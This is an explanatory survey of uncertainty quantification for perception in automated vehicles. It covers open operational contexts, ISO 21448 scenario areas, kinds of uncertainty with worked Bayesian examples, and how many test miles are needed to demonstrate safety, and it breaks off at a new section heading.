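# Uncertainty quantification for perception systems in open environments

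## Perception in environments that cannot be foreseen

Perception systems give machines a description of their surroundings. In an automated car, software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of nearby road users with their positions and speeds. The car steers and brakes based on this list, so mistakes in it can kill people. Uncertainty quantification means estimating numerically how uncertain such a description is, including how likely it is that the object ahead is a pedestrian, how far off its estimated speed may be, and how often the system misses something altogether. A machine can use these numbers to slow down when uncertainty is high, and manufacturers need them to argue that a system is safe enough to release.

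The task is hardest in public places. A car in a city can encounter things its designers did not foresee, whereas a factory sorting machine receives only what its operators put on the belt. Trains, drones and mobile robots that work among the public face the same problem as cars, though most of the evidence comes from cars. Burton (2022), in *Safety assurance under uncertainty*, mentions driverless trains and industrial robots alongside automated cars, and *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* proposes evaluating the perception components of trains in simulation.

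### From sensor signals to a list of objects

The software of an automated car usually has three large blocks, which *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) sets out as perception, then comprehension of the situation and choice of an action, then trajectory planning and motion control. Perception comes first, so its errors reach everything after it. It works in steps:

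1. **Sensing.** A camera records arrays of pixels, a lidar a cloud of points, a radar the distance and speed of whatever reflects its waves. Rain, low sun and the place where the sensor sits on the car all shape the data before any software runs.
2. **Detection.** A learned model, typically a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the objects, takes in the data and puts out boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "truck".
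3. **Fusion.** Software combines what the different sensors deliver, so that one pedestrian picked up by camera and lidar becomes one object. Some designs fuse the raw data before detection.
4. **Tracking.** Software links detections from successive moments to the same object. This yields a path and a speed, and it keeps a cyclist on the list who disappears briefly behind a van.
5. **Handover.** The planner receives the finished list of objects, which engineers call the world model.

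Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, sort the uncertainties of a world model by whether they concern an object's state, existence or class. A state error might be underestimating a car's speed. An existence error is either missing a road user or reporting a ghost object where the road is empty. A class error might be listing a pedestrian as a cyclist. Ghost objects can be dangerous too. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, use the example of automatic emergency braking, where a false detection makes the car brake unnecessarily and the driver behind may run into it.

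### Why a learned detector has no complete specification

In ordinary software engineering, one person specifies what a program must do for every permitted input, and another checks that the program does it. *The missing link* (2021) describes the perception task in the same form, as a function *T*: *X* → *Y* from inputs, such as camera images, to correct outputs, such as the right set of boxes. A detector is a program that computes another function, *C*: *X* → *Y*, which its developers intend to approximate *T*. But nobody has a complete specification of *T*. The developers have only samples of it, which are images on which a person has drawn the right boxes.

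Under the same definition, the probability of each image depends on the detector in use, because a car that overlooks objects drives differently from one that does not and so encounters different scenes. Data recorded with last year's detector may therefore not match what a car encounters with this year's.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) takes "pedestrian" as an example of why even a patient engineer could not write *T* down. A rule for recognizing a pedestrian has to mention other things, such as a head or legs, and applying the rule to an array of pixels requires definitions of those things too. They are no easier to define over pixels than the pedestrian was, so the definition is never complete.

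Partial specifications are possible and useful. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) would list pedestrians' pose, extent, motion and activity; the features that make them harder to detect (lighting, occlusion, clothing, crowding); and the required detection range and the permitted uncertainty and delay in each kind of scenario. Such a list guides testing, but it does not determine whether a dark shape in a given image is a person. Engineers interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) had trouble specifying requirements for a whole perception system and often used high-level metrics instead. One described running several algorithms in parallel, expecting that they would be unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. That holds only if the algorithms fail for different reasons.

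The training set is therefore the nearest thing to a full specification. Hoss and colleagues conclude from earlier work that if nobody can fully specify perception, nobody can fully verify it either, and testing it remains incomplete in general.

### The open context

A detector that made no mistakes on images like those in its training set would still have to work in streets that change. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) describes public environments as an open context because they are infinitely complex and keep evolving. They have infinitely many characteristics, possible interactions and effects, so no formal description of them is complete. Characteristics and interactions that nobody has seen before can also appear suddenly, including after the product has gone on sale. Shared electric scooters were one example.

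Most characteristics of a street do not matter for driving, but which ones do depends on the car's design. Metal structures at the roadside matter to a car with radar. Heat radiation may be irrelevant to a car without a thermal sensor, unless it disturbs some other part. Engineers therefore cannot list the relevant characteristics before designing the car, because the list changes with the design.

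Poddey and colleagues represent this dependence as a triangle whose corners are the purpose (such as autonomous driving on a highway), the context (German highways in daytime) and the realization (the technical system). Nobody can describe any corner completely, and the description of each depends on the other two. The description of the purpose is incomplete because people can usually judge what a car should have done in a particular situation but cannot go through all situations beforehand, so they leave out some of what they intend. The description of the realization is incomplete because the behavior of a complex system emerges from interactions among its parts.

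The triangle distinguishes verification from validation, which people mix up in everyday speech. Verification checks whether a system matches its specification, both of which people can, at least in principle, write down in full. Validation checks whether a system built to that specification serves its purpose in the real context. A car can pass every verification test and still be dangerous because its specification left something out. Such an omission is worse than a random hardware fault in one respect, since every car built to the specification shares it. Poddey and colleagues add that tests derived from the same mistaken assumptions may appear to confirm them, and propose monitors that check assumptions during operation.

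Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, think that machine learning gets too much of the blame for the problems of open environments. Learned models do bring difficulties of their own, above all that engineers cannot follow their inner workings and that a slight change of input can change the output a great deal. But a car driven by hand-written rules would also meet situations its developers had not foreseen, as would one driven by a fully transparent neural network. Nolte and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can reduce the risk from the open world but not eliminate it, and that they must monitor their fleets after release and be ready, in severe cases, to take them off the road.

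### Narrowing the context

Manufacturers can limit the range of conditions a system faces. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including places, weather, times of day and types of road. The term comes from SAE J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation from 0 (none) to 5 (everywhere, without a driver). A robotaxi company might restrict its cars to certain districts of one city and keep them in the depot when it snows.

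*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (Marko, Möhlmann et al., 2020) describes a dilemma in defining an operational design domain (ODD), which divides the world into relevant and irrelevant parts. Every such division is "inherently wrong" because anything physically possible can happen, but without one there is no finite specification to build to. For example, cyclists and pedestrians are not allowed on highways, but occasionally one of them uses one. Even inside the ODD, there are too many combinations of weather, road and behavior to test.

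Their argument applies more strongly in some environments than in others. They grant that engineers can identify the relevant conditions on highways with high confidence, though a small chance of surprise remains. That chance is considerably larger in city traffic. A shuttle on a fixed route at walking pace has a milder form of the problem than a robotaxi downtown, so an argument that is compelling for the robotaxi may be overcautious for the shuttle. Much also depends on who deals with the surprise. Up to level 2, a human driver supervises and is responsible for whatever the system cannot handle, whereas at higher levels the vehicle takes over that task.

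### Hazards without a malfunction

The car industry's older safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, in which a broken component or a software bug makes the car do something its designers did not intend. The standard assumes that the intended function is itself safe. That assumption is in doubt for perception, because a camera system with no hardware or software defects may still miss a person in dark clothing at dusk.

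*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually called ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards of this second sort. It traces them to functional insufficiencies, which are either gaps in the specification or limits in the implementation's performance. The 2021 draft gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps. The 2022 edition extends to all levels of automation, whereas its 2019 forerunner was written for driver assistance.

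An insufficiency can go unnoticed for a long time, until a triggering condition, a specific circumstance in the scenario, turns it into hazardous behavior. For example, a detector's weakness with glare is harmless until the sun is low. Engineers look for triggering conditions mainly by expert analysis. Adee points out in a thesis on such analyses that an open context may contain triggering conditions that are not evident to the expert, and that new ones may emerge, whereas the usual safety model is built once and not updated.

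ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two properties, whether the developers know them and whether they lead to hazardous behavior. This gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Safety work aims to enlarge area 1 and shrink areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) applies this scheme to navigation software in a simulator. A program generates layouts with features such as clutter, occlusion or narrow passages. A layout that makes the software violate a safety boundary counts as a discovery from area 3. Engineers then record it as a known hazard in area 2, develop a remedy, and move it to area 1 once they can show that the risk is acceptable.

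The two hazardous areas require different evidence. For area 2, developers can work through a list of known scenarios, testing sensors, planning algorithms and the whole vehicle. For area 3, where the hazardous scenarios are unknown and cannot be listed, developers must still show that the remaining risk from them meets a criterion fixed beforehand, according to Betschinske and colleagues' summary of the standard. The recommended means include exploring real traffic and long-term tests with a fleet. After release, developers must keep checking whether their estimate of that risk was accurate.

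Such scenarios do turn up in operation. In June 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles after several had driven into closed freeway zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. The software could not recognize construction zones and ramp closures on freeways, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The failure to stay stopped could lie in perception or in planning. Any list of driving situations would include roadworks and police officers, but even a familiar scenario can belong to area 3 as long as nobody knows that this particular system fails in it.

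### The central claim

From the openness of the context, Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023), in *SafeSens*, draw a conclusion about safety evidence. Perception systems work in environments that are "neither foreseeable nor deterministic", and quantifying their uncertainty is therefore vital. Safety assurance that relies on field tests or on corner cases alone (rare or unusual situations that a system may handle badly) is not feasible. The three researchers, who work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Germany, give a brief reason, that the effort and the potential risks are high, and propose simulation with simplified models of the perception components. Other authors supply further grounds. Put together, the argument runs:

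1. Nobody can enumerate the context in which the system will work.
2. Field tests are too few, and too unrepresentative of that context, to establish safety alone.
3. Corner cases show how a system behaves in particular situations, but say nothing about how frequent those situations are.
4. Evidence for safety must therefore state its own uncertainty.

Premise 2 combines two problems that need different remedies, too few miles and unrepresentative miles. A larger fleet collects more miles, but they are still unrepresentative if the cars avoid snow or the city changes. Poddey and colleagues hold that drawing a representative sample requires first analyzing which features of purpose, context and realization matter, and under premise 1 that analysis is never complete. They still regard real-world observation as the only way to discover what the engineers' model lacks, so the word "alone" in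 premise 2 is important, because observation is necessary even though it is insufficient by itself.

The step to the conclusion is less secure than it looks. If tests are incomplete, anyone making an honest safety case has to admit it, but they may not be able to quantify what is missing. A number without a basis might do more harm than admitting ignorance. The following sections examine each premise and the step to the conclusion. They begin with the meaning of "uncertainty", because the word covers several kinds of doubt and more data reduces only some of them.

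## Three kinds of uncertainty: chance, ignorance and missing concepts

The same probability can express different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give the example of someone who speaks no Swahili and has to guess whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". That person may give each answer a probability of one half, just as for a coin toss. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, but not about the next toss. In both cases the person can be sure that one of the two answers is right, whereas developers of a perception system for an open context cannot be sure that the right answer is among the available options.

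### Shortcomings of a model

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, a 2020 paper by Gansch and Adee of the car supplier Bosch, distinguishes aleatory, epistemic and ontological uncertainty. It treats uncertainty as a property of the models that engineers use, such as equations, fault analyses or a mental picture of traffic. Its example is a universe that contains only two planets, each a point mass. Newton's laws give a deterministic model, in which the starting positions and velocities determine every later position. An engineer could also build a probabilistic model by observing the planets many times and recording how often each one is in each region of space. Both models are correct, and they serve different purposes.

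Aleatory uncertainty is the randomness in a process under a given probabilistic model. In the frequency model, a planet's position at a particular moment is random, and further observations make the frequencies more exact but do not remove the randomness. In Newton's model, the same planet has no aleatory uncertainty. Suppose an engineer's model gives each pedestrian at a certain crossing a 5% probability of stepping out in front of a car. Even if 5% is exactly right, nobody relying on that model can know whether the next pedestrian will step out.

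Epistemic uncertainty is a "known unknown", something the modeler knows they don't know about the model. The recorded frequencies come from a limited number of observations, so they differ from the true ones, but more observations tend to narrow the gap. Newton's model also has epistemic uncertainty if the planets are lumpy, because treating them as point masses ignores how their mass is distributed. If a car's detector misses 20 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test, its estimated miss rate is 2%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. If it misses 2,000 of 100,000 under the same conditions, the estimate is still 2%, but the interval shrinks to between 1.9% and 2.1%.

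Ontological uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant that the model leaves out, an "unknown unknown". Suppose the two planets leave their predicted paths because of a third planet. Both models are now wrong, and neither longer records nor finer calculations with two planets will fix them. Shared electric scooters created the same problem for developers who had classified people in traffic as either pedestrians or cyclists. A scooter rider stands upright like a pedestrian but can move as fast as a bicycle, so software that classifies the rider as a pedestrian will predict the wrong position a second later. Somebody has to notice scooters and add them to the model, because more pictures of pedestrians won't correct the error.

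Gansch and Adee admit that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is to ask whether a model is inaccurate or incorrect, and how much the new behavior surprises people. But the point-mass model omits both the uneven mass of a lumpy planet and the third planet, and the difference is that the modeler knows about the uneven mass. The classification therefore depends on the modeler, so the same hazard can be ontological for one manufacturer and epistemic for a competitor that has already encountered it.

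### A calculation with unknown objects

Gansch and Adee represent all three kinds of uncertainty in one small Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect random variables, and each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. Their network has two variables, the object in front of a camera and the output of the software that classifies it. The designers expect only cars and pedestrians, but add an "unknown" object to allow for anything else.

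| Actual object | Share of encounters | Output "car" | Output "pedestrian" | "Car or pedestrian" | Output "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Pedestrian | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Unknown | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The shares in the second column represent aleatory uncertainty because they describe what the camera will encounter only in terms of chance. The "car or pedestrian" column represents epistemic uncertainty, the probability that the engineers cannot yet divide between "car" and "pedestrian"; the classifier never outputs "car or pedestrian". This method comes from evidence theory, which lets people assign probability to a set of outcomes as a whole. The classifier therefore labels a real car "car" with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95, and further tests would narrow that range. The bottom row represents ontological uncertainty.

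Suppose the output is "none". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the object is an unknown one is

0.1 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.045 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.07 / 0.1105 ≈ 63%.

Unknown objects make up 10% of encounters but 63% of the cases in which the software outputs "none". The network has no state for an empty road, so the 63% applies only when an object is present. On a real road, most outputs of "none" would be correct.

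As printed, the bottom row adds up to 0.9 instead of 1. Scaling it up to 1 gives about 66%, and the answer stays between 63% and 66% however the missing 0.1 is distributed among the outputs. The share of unknown objects matters far more. If cars were still twice as common as pedestrians, the answer would fall to 14% with a share of 0.01 and to 1.5% with a share of 0.001.

An output of "car" does not rule out an unknown object either. If the whole 0.2 in the bottom row belongs under "car", up to 3.6% of the objects reported as cars are something else. The 0.2 may not be realistic, because classifiers can be confidently wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show a photograph that a neural network misclassified as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty.

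Gansch and Adee use the share of 0.1 only as an illustration and do not derive it. To estimate a real figure, a manufacturer's engineers could drive for a thousand hours and record every object that was neither a car nor a pedestrian. But they could then add each recorded type of object to the model as a class, and the "unknown" share has to cover the types that were not recorded. Statisticians can estimate the total probability of these unseen types if later drives resemble earlier ones, which nobody can guarantee in an open context.

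Experts could instead supply the figure as a degree of belief. Der Kiureghian, in *Structural and System Reliability*, defends such estimates with the example of an engineer who needs to know the depth of the bedrock under a building site but has no money for a borehole. The engineer has to give a probability, which expresses the engineer's belief about the rock rather than a property of the rock itself. That engineer can at least use boreholes on neighboring sites or time how long shock waves take to bounce back, whereas experts have much less evidence about objects that nobody has thought of. Engineers can also work backwards and calculate how large the unknown share could be before the system became unacceptable. This requires no estimate of the share, but it does not show whether the actual share is below that limit.

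### Where numbers stop being available

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, adopt Knight's division of decisions into three types. In a decision under certainty, people know the consequences of every option. Under risk, they know the possible futures and their probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the possible futures but not the probabilities. Burton and Herd think safety work should aim for decisions under risk wherever certainty is out of reach. Even a decision under uncertainty presupposes a list of possible futures, so the scheme does not cover the scooter that nobody foresaw.

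For a finer scale they turn to the economist Sheila Dow, who holds that a probability is measurable only if people know both the full range of outcomes and the structure that generates them. Dow's scale has four relevant levels, shown here with road examples:

| Level | What is in doubt | How far numbers reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome of a random process | Variance | Scatter in repeated lidar measurements of the distance to a wall |
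| 2 | A claim, given the evidence | Degree of belief, confidence interval | A miss rate of 2%, give or take 0.9 points |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | Subjective probabilities, evidence theory | Whether the test images included enough rain |
| 4 | The structure of the system and its surroundings | At best a subjective ranking | Whether the list of object classes covers what is on the street |

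Burton and Herd grade the uncertainty at each level on a scale by Bradley and Drechsler, which runs from certainty through mild uncertainty (enough information for a precise judgment) and severe uncertainty (enough for a partial or imprecise one) to ignorance (not enough for any judgment). For example, developers might have only mild uncertainty at levels 1 and 2 because they have measured how robust a detector is and stated a proper confidence interval. But the interval does not reduce their uncertainty at levels 3 and 4 if they cannot show that their test images are a fair sample of what the car will encounter. Burton and Herd would place high confidence in a safety argument only if the uncertainty is mild at all four levels.

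They identify ontological uncertainty with severe uncertainty or ignorance at level 4, and regard it as unmanageable from within the system. Only someone outside, with other knowledge of the system and its environment, can resolve it. For a car, this might be an engineer who notices scooters in the fleet's recordings. The 0.1 in Gansch and Adee's network meets neither of Dow's conditions, since nobody knows the range of unknown objects or what determines how often they appear. The number is not a measurement, however many decimal places it has, but it is still useful for exploring consequences.

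### Disputes over the line between chance and ignorance

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. The same uncertainty can therefore be classified differently under different models. Der Kiureghian's example is uncertainty about the wind speed at the surface of a building. It is aleatory for an engineer with only a record of measurements, and at least partly epistemic for one with a physical model that predicts wind from atmospheric conditions.

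A change of sensors can have the same effect. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe two classes that overlap when the software uses one feature but separate cleanly when it uses two. At night, a person in dark clothing and a post may look the same to a camera, and more camera images won't help distinguish them, but a thermal sensor might. The uncertainty is irreducible only while the camera is the only sensor. However, a model with more inputs needs more data, so adding a feature increases epistemic uncertainty as it reduces aleatory uncertainty.

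This objection does not refute Gansch and Adee's definition, under which aleatory uncertainty is irreducible only for a given choice of model. But it is a reason not to treat the label as final. An engineer who classifies the night-time confusion as aleatory may never ask whether a different sensor would fix it.

Machine-learning researchers, who mostly write "aleatoric", have more recently criticized the distinction itself. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, use the example of a learner that has narrowed an unknown probability down to either 0 or 1 to show how much the definitions differ. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree would say it is at its maximum, since one model predicts that the event will certainly happen and the other that it certainly will not. Those who measure it by the number of remaining models would say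 it is close to its minimum, because only two are left. Others use the distance between the input and the training data, and the example does not give them enough information to answer.

Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments by Mucsányi and others in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The supposedly aleatoric estimates also detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic ones, which are traditionally used for that task. Kirchhof and colleagues are mainly concerned with chatbots, and they grant that separate estimates have been useful in more structured tasks such as classification, which perception more closely resembles. The correlations are still a problem for perception, because several of the experiments they draw on used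 image classifiers, and a developer who treats two nearly identical signals as separate diagnoses will misjudge what the system needs.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the confusion comes from having too few terms. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the randomness in their training data, the randomness in their test data, the spread of a model's predictions, and the part of that spread that would remain after unlimited training. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose defining uncertainty in terms of decisions. The uncertainty of a belief is then the loss a person expects from the best action available under it, and the reducible part is how much they expect new data to lower that loss.

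Suppose a car gives a dark shape a 20% chance of being a pedestrian, and the loss is 1 for braking needlessly and 100 for hitting someone. The expected loss is 0.8 for braking and 20 for driving on, so braking is best and its expected loss, 0.8, is the uncertainty. If one more radar reading would show for certain whether the shape is a pedestrian, that reading could remove all of the uncertainty. This approach gives a clear answer for each decision, but it requires an agreed loss for every outcome and still relies on the 20% being a sensible belief.

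In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty contradicts the usual way of measuring it. The definition is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. The usual measure is how much researchers would learn about an outcome if they knew the hidden facts behind it. Young constructs a case with two regions, which one can picture as day and night. A hidden coin toss decides what happens at night but has no influence on what happens by day, and all the training data come from the daytime. By the usual measure, the uncertainty about the night is entirely epistemic, because knowing how the coin landed would remove it. But adding more daytime recordings, even a million, would not reduce this uncertainty, although a single recording made at night would remove it.

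Young concludes that calling uncertainty reducible requires saying which data would reduce it. This replaces the usual two kinds of uncertainty with three: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would reduce. Including a small share of night recordings helps little at first. If one recording in 100,000 comes from the night, about 90% of the uncertainty remains on average after 10,000 recordings. Fleet data have the same weakness wherever informative situations are rare. Young's third kind is still not ontological uncertainty, because the modeler in the example knows that night exists and that something about it is undecided.

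Similar disagreements appear in the engineering literature. In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) surveyed 186 studies of machines in which software controls physical processes. They consider the two-way split useful but too coarse for the way engineers discuss uncertainty. Weather, for example, creates aleatoric uncertainty because it varies, and also epistemic uncertainty if the developers have modeled it badly or tested too little in it.

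### Why the kinds still matter

Structural engineers keep the distinction because it affects the failure probabilities they calculate. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) considers a structure whose strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, under a load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both follow normal distributions, the load exceeds the strength with a probability of Φ(−30/√(10² + 4²)), or about 0.27%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same calculation applies to a car if strength is replaced by the distance in meters at which the car detects a pedestrian, and load by the distance it needs to stop.

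The 0.27% is exact only if the means and standard deviations are. If engineers know only that the mean stopping distance is between 16 and 24 meters, the failure probability could be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.79%, a tenfold range. Li and colleagues want engineers to keep this range visible, while Der Kiureghian prefers to combine everything into a single predictive probability for making decisions. The single number may be enough for a car that must decide within a tenth of a second whether to brake, but a manufacturer deciding whether to test for another six months also needs the range, because testing can narrow it.

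Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give a further reason that applies directly to redundant sensors. Epistemic uncertainty can make otherwise independent events dependent. Suppose a car has two cameras of the same type, whose miss rate in fog is either 1% or 9%, with equal probability, and that for a given rate the cameras miss pedestrians independently. The average rate is 5%, so an engineer who treats 5% as known will expect both cameras to miss a pedestrian in 0.25% of cases. The correct figure is 0.41%, the average of 0.01² and 0.09², because both cameras have the same unknown rate. With three such cameras, the engineer's estimate would be too low by a factor of almost three.

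Gansch and Adee argue for the distinction because different kinds of uncertainty need different remedies. The four remedies they name are prevention, removal, tolerance and forecasting. Prevention means avoiding uncertainty by using simpler designs or a narrower operational design domain. They would try this first, since it makes further measures unnecessary.

Engineers remove uncertainty by learning more, and what they need to learn depends on the kind of uncertainty. To reduce the epistemic uncertainty in the network, they test the classifier on more cars and pedestrians until the values in the "car or pedestrian" column shrink. Those tests don't reduce the uncertainty in the bottom row, which requires engineers to study the surroundings again and add new classes to the model. Part of this work can happen only after release, through observation in the field.

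Tolerance means building a system that copes with the uncertainty that remains. Designers can overlap the fields of view of different sensors, or use learned models that estimate their own uncertainty. Gansch and Adee consider tolerance weakest against ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. This may be too pessimistic for some designs. A lidar that detects any solid obstacle gives some protection against objects for which nobody has defined a class, though it will not predict how they move.

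Forecasting means estimating how much uncertainty is left, and how much will arise later, to decide whether to release a product. This requires a figure like the 0.1. Gansch and Adee suggest that a manufacturer might argue for release by showing that ontological uncertainty is low enough. To show this, its engineers need evidence about things missing from their own model, so they have to go back to observing real roads.

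## What field tests can and cannot show

The most direct field test is to drive a car on real roads and count its crashes. This requires no list of object classes, because a crash counts whether or not anyone foresaw its cause. But fatal crashes are so rare per mile that even a dangerous car can drive a long way before it kills anyone.

### How many miles without a death

Suppose a car has the same small probability *r* of a fatal event in every mile, and what happens in one mile does not affect the next. The probability of driving *n* miles without a fatal event is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very nearly e^(−*rn*). If that probability is 5% and the car gets through anyway, a tester can reject a rate of *r* or higher with 95% confidence. Setting e^(−*rn*) equal to 0.05 gives

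*n* = −ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*.

In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculates that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

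The 95% is the chance that the test fails a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, not the chance that a particular car is safe. A car twice as safe still has only a 22% chance of passing, because half the human rate would mean an expected 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles. Even a car ten times as safe fails about one time in four.

If the tester allows for a death, the test must cover more miles. With *m* = *rn* as the expected number of deaths, the probability of at most one death is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*), which falls to 5% at *m* = 4.74. The probability of at most two falls to 5% at *m* = 6.30. The required distances are 4.74/*r* and 6.30/*r*, or 435 million and 578 million miles at the human rate. The tester must choose how many deaths to allow before the test begins. If a company planned for no deaths but would extend the test to 435 million miles if one occurred, a car no better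 than human drivers would have a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct a similar calculation for automatic emergency braking from the safety standard ISO 21448. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions to get the average distance between collisions. They may make this figure stricter with a safety factor. They then calculate how far the system must drive to show that its average distance between unnecessary braking events is longer than this figure. They repeat the calculation for every kind of hazardous behavior. The required test distance is much more manageable when the benchmark is rear-end collisions rather than deaths, because collisions are far more common.

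### Why estimates and comparisons take billions of miles

A bound on the death rate does not give the actual rate. Estimating the rate requires observing deaths, and the random scatter in a count is roughly the square root of the count. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At human drivers' death rate, that corresponds to 8.8 billion miles.

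Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes even longer if the improvement is modest. If the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, we would expect about 99 deaths over 11.3 billion miles, compared with about 124 for human drivers. That gap of 25 is about two and a half times the standard deviation of the car's count, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. After 5 billion miles, the chance is only 50%. An 80% chance of detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

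Injuries and crashes are more frequent, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no events in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
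| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic because they treat the human fatality rate as fixed and exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because vehicle design improved. A self-driving car that is as safe as human drivers at the start of a long test may therefore be less safe than they are by the end.

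A contributor to a safety engineers' mailing list, in a 2025 discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts the arithmetic but questions the assumed fleet of only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week without a human driver. At 4 million miles a week, a fleet would take about 16 months to drive 275 million miles and over 40 years to drive 8.8 billion. But a fleet of that size is already a commercial service, so its miles can't help anyone decide whether to launch it.

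### What prior evidence can save

The calculation so far ignores everything engineers know about a car before it goes on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) adds this knowledge through Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states a belief about the death rate and updates it with the test results. An ordinary Bayesian analysis requires the assessor to give a starting probability for every possible rate. When testing produces few or no deaths, these probabilities largely determine the answer, and the assessor can rarely justify all of them.

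Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the car meets an engineering goal, a rate of at most ε. Infinitely many complete beliefs are compatible with this statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the lowest final confidence that the rate is below the required bound *p*. If nobody has died, this worst case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. A much more dangerous car would probably have killed someone already, so a car just above the bound is the hardest to rule out. The odds that the car meets the bound are then very nearly

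θ / (1 − θ) × e^((*p* − ε)*n*).

Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. The odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the test must multiply them by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor's initial confidence is only 10%, the odds must grow by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles. "95% confidence" has a different meaning in each method, since only the Bayesian one gives a probability that the car is safe enough.

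By the same method, a single death would raise the distance the assessor needs from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with 435 million in the classical calculation. The worst-case belief now puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car, with a rate of one death in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest that Zhao and colleagues consider possible given sudden mechanical failures. A death would be so unlikely with such a car that it is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative. The method also never supports a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below that goal.

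The saving therefore depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulation, along with a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and contains no learned software, so engineers can verify it by established methods. They would base the initial confidence on how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Driverless cars have no such history. Showing directly that one is a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. For perception in an open context, the 90% is thus mostly expert judgment about the same question that the road test was supposed to settle.

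### Injuries: a record that is long enough

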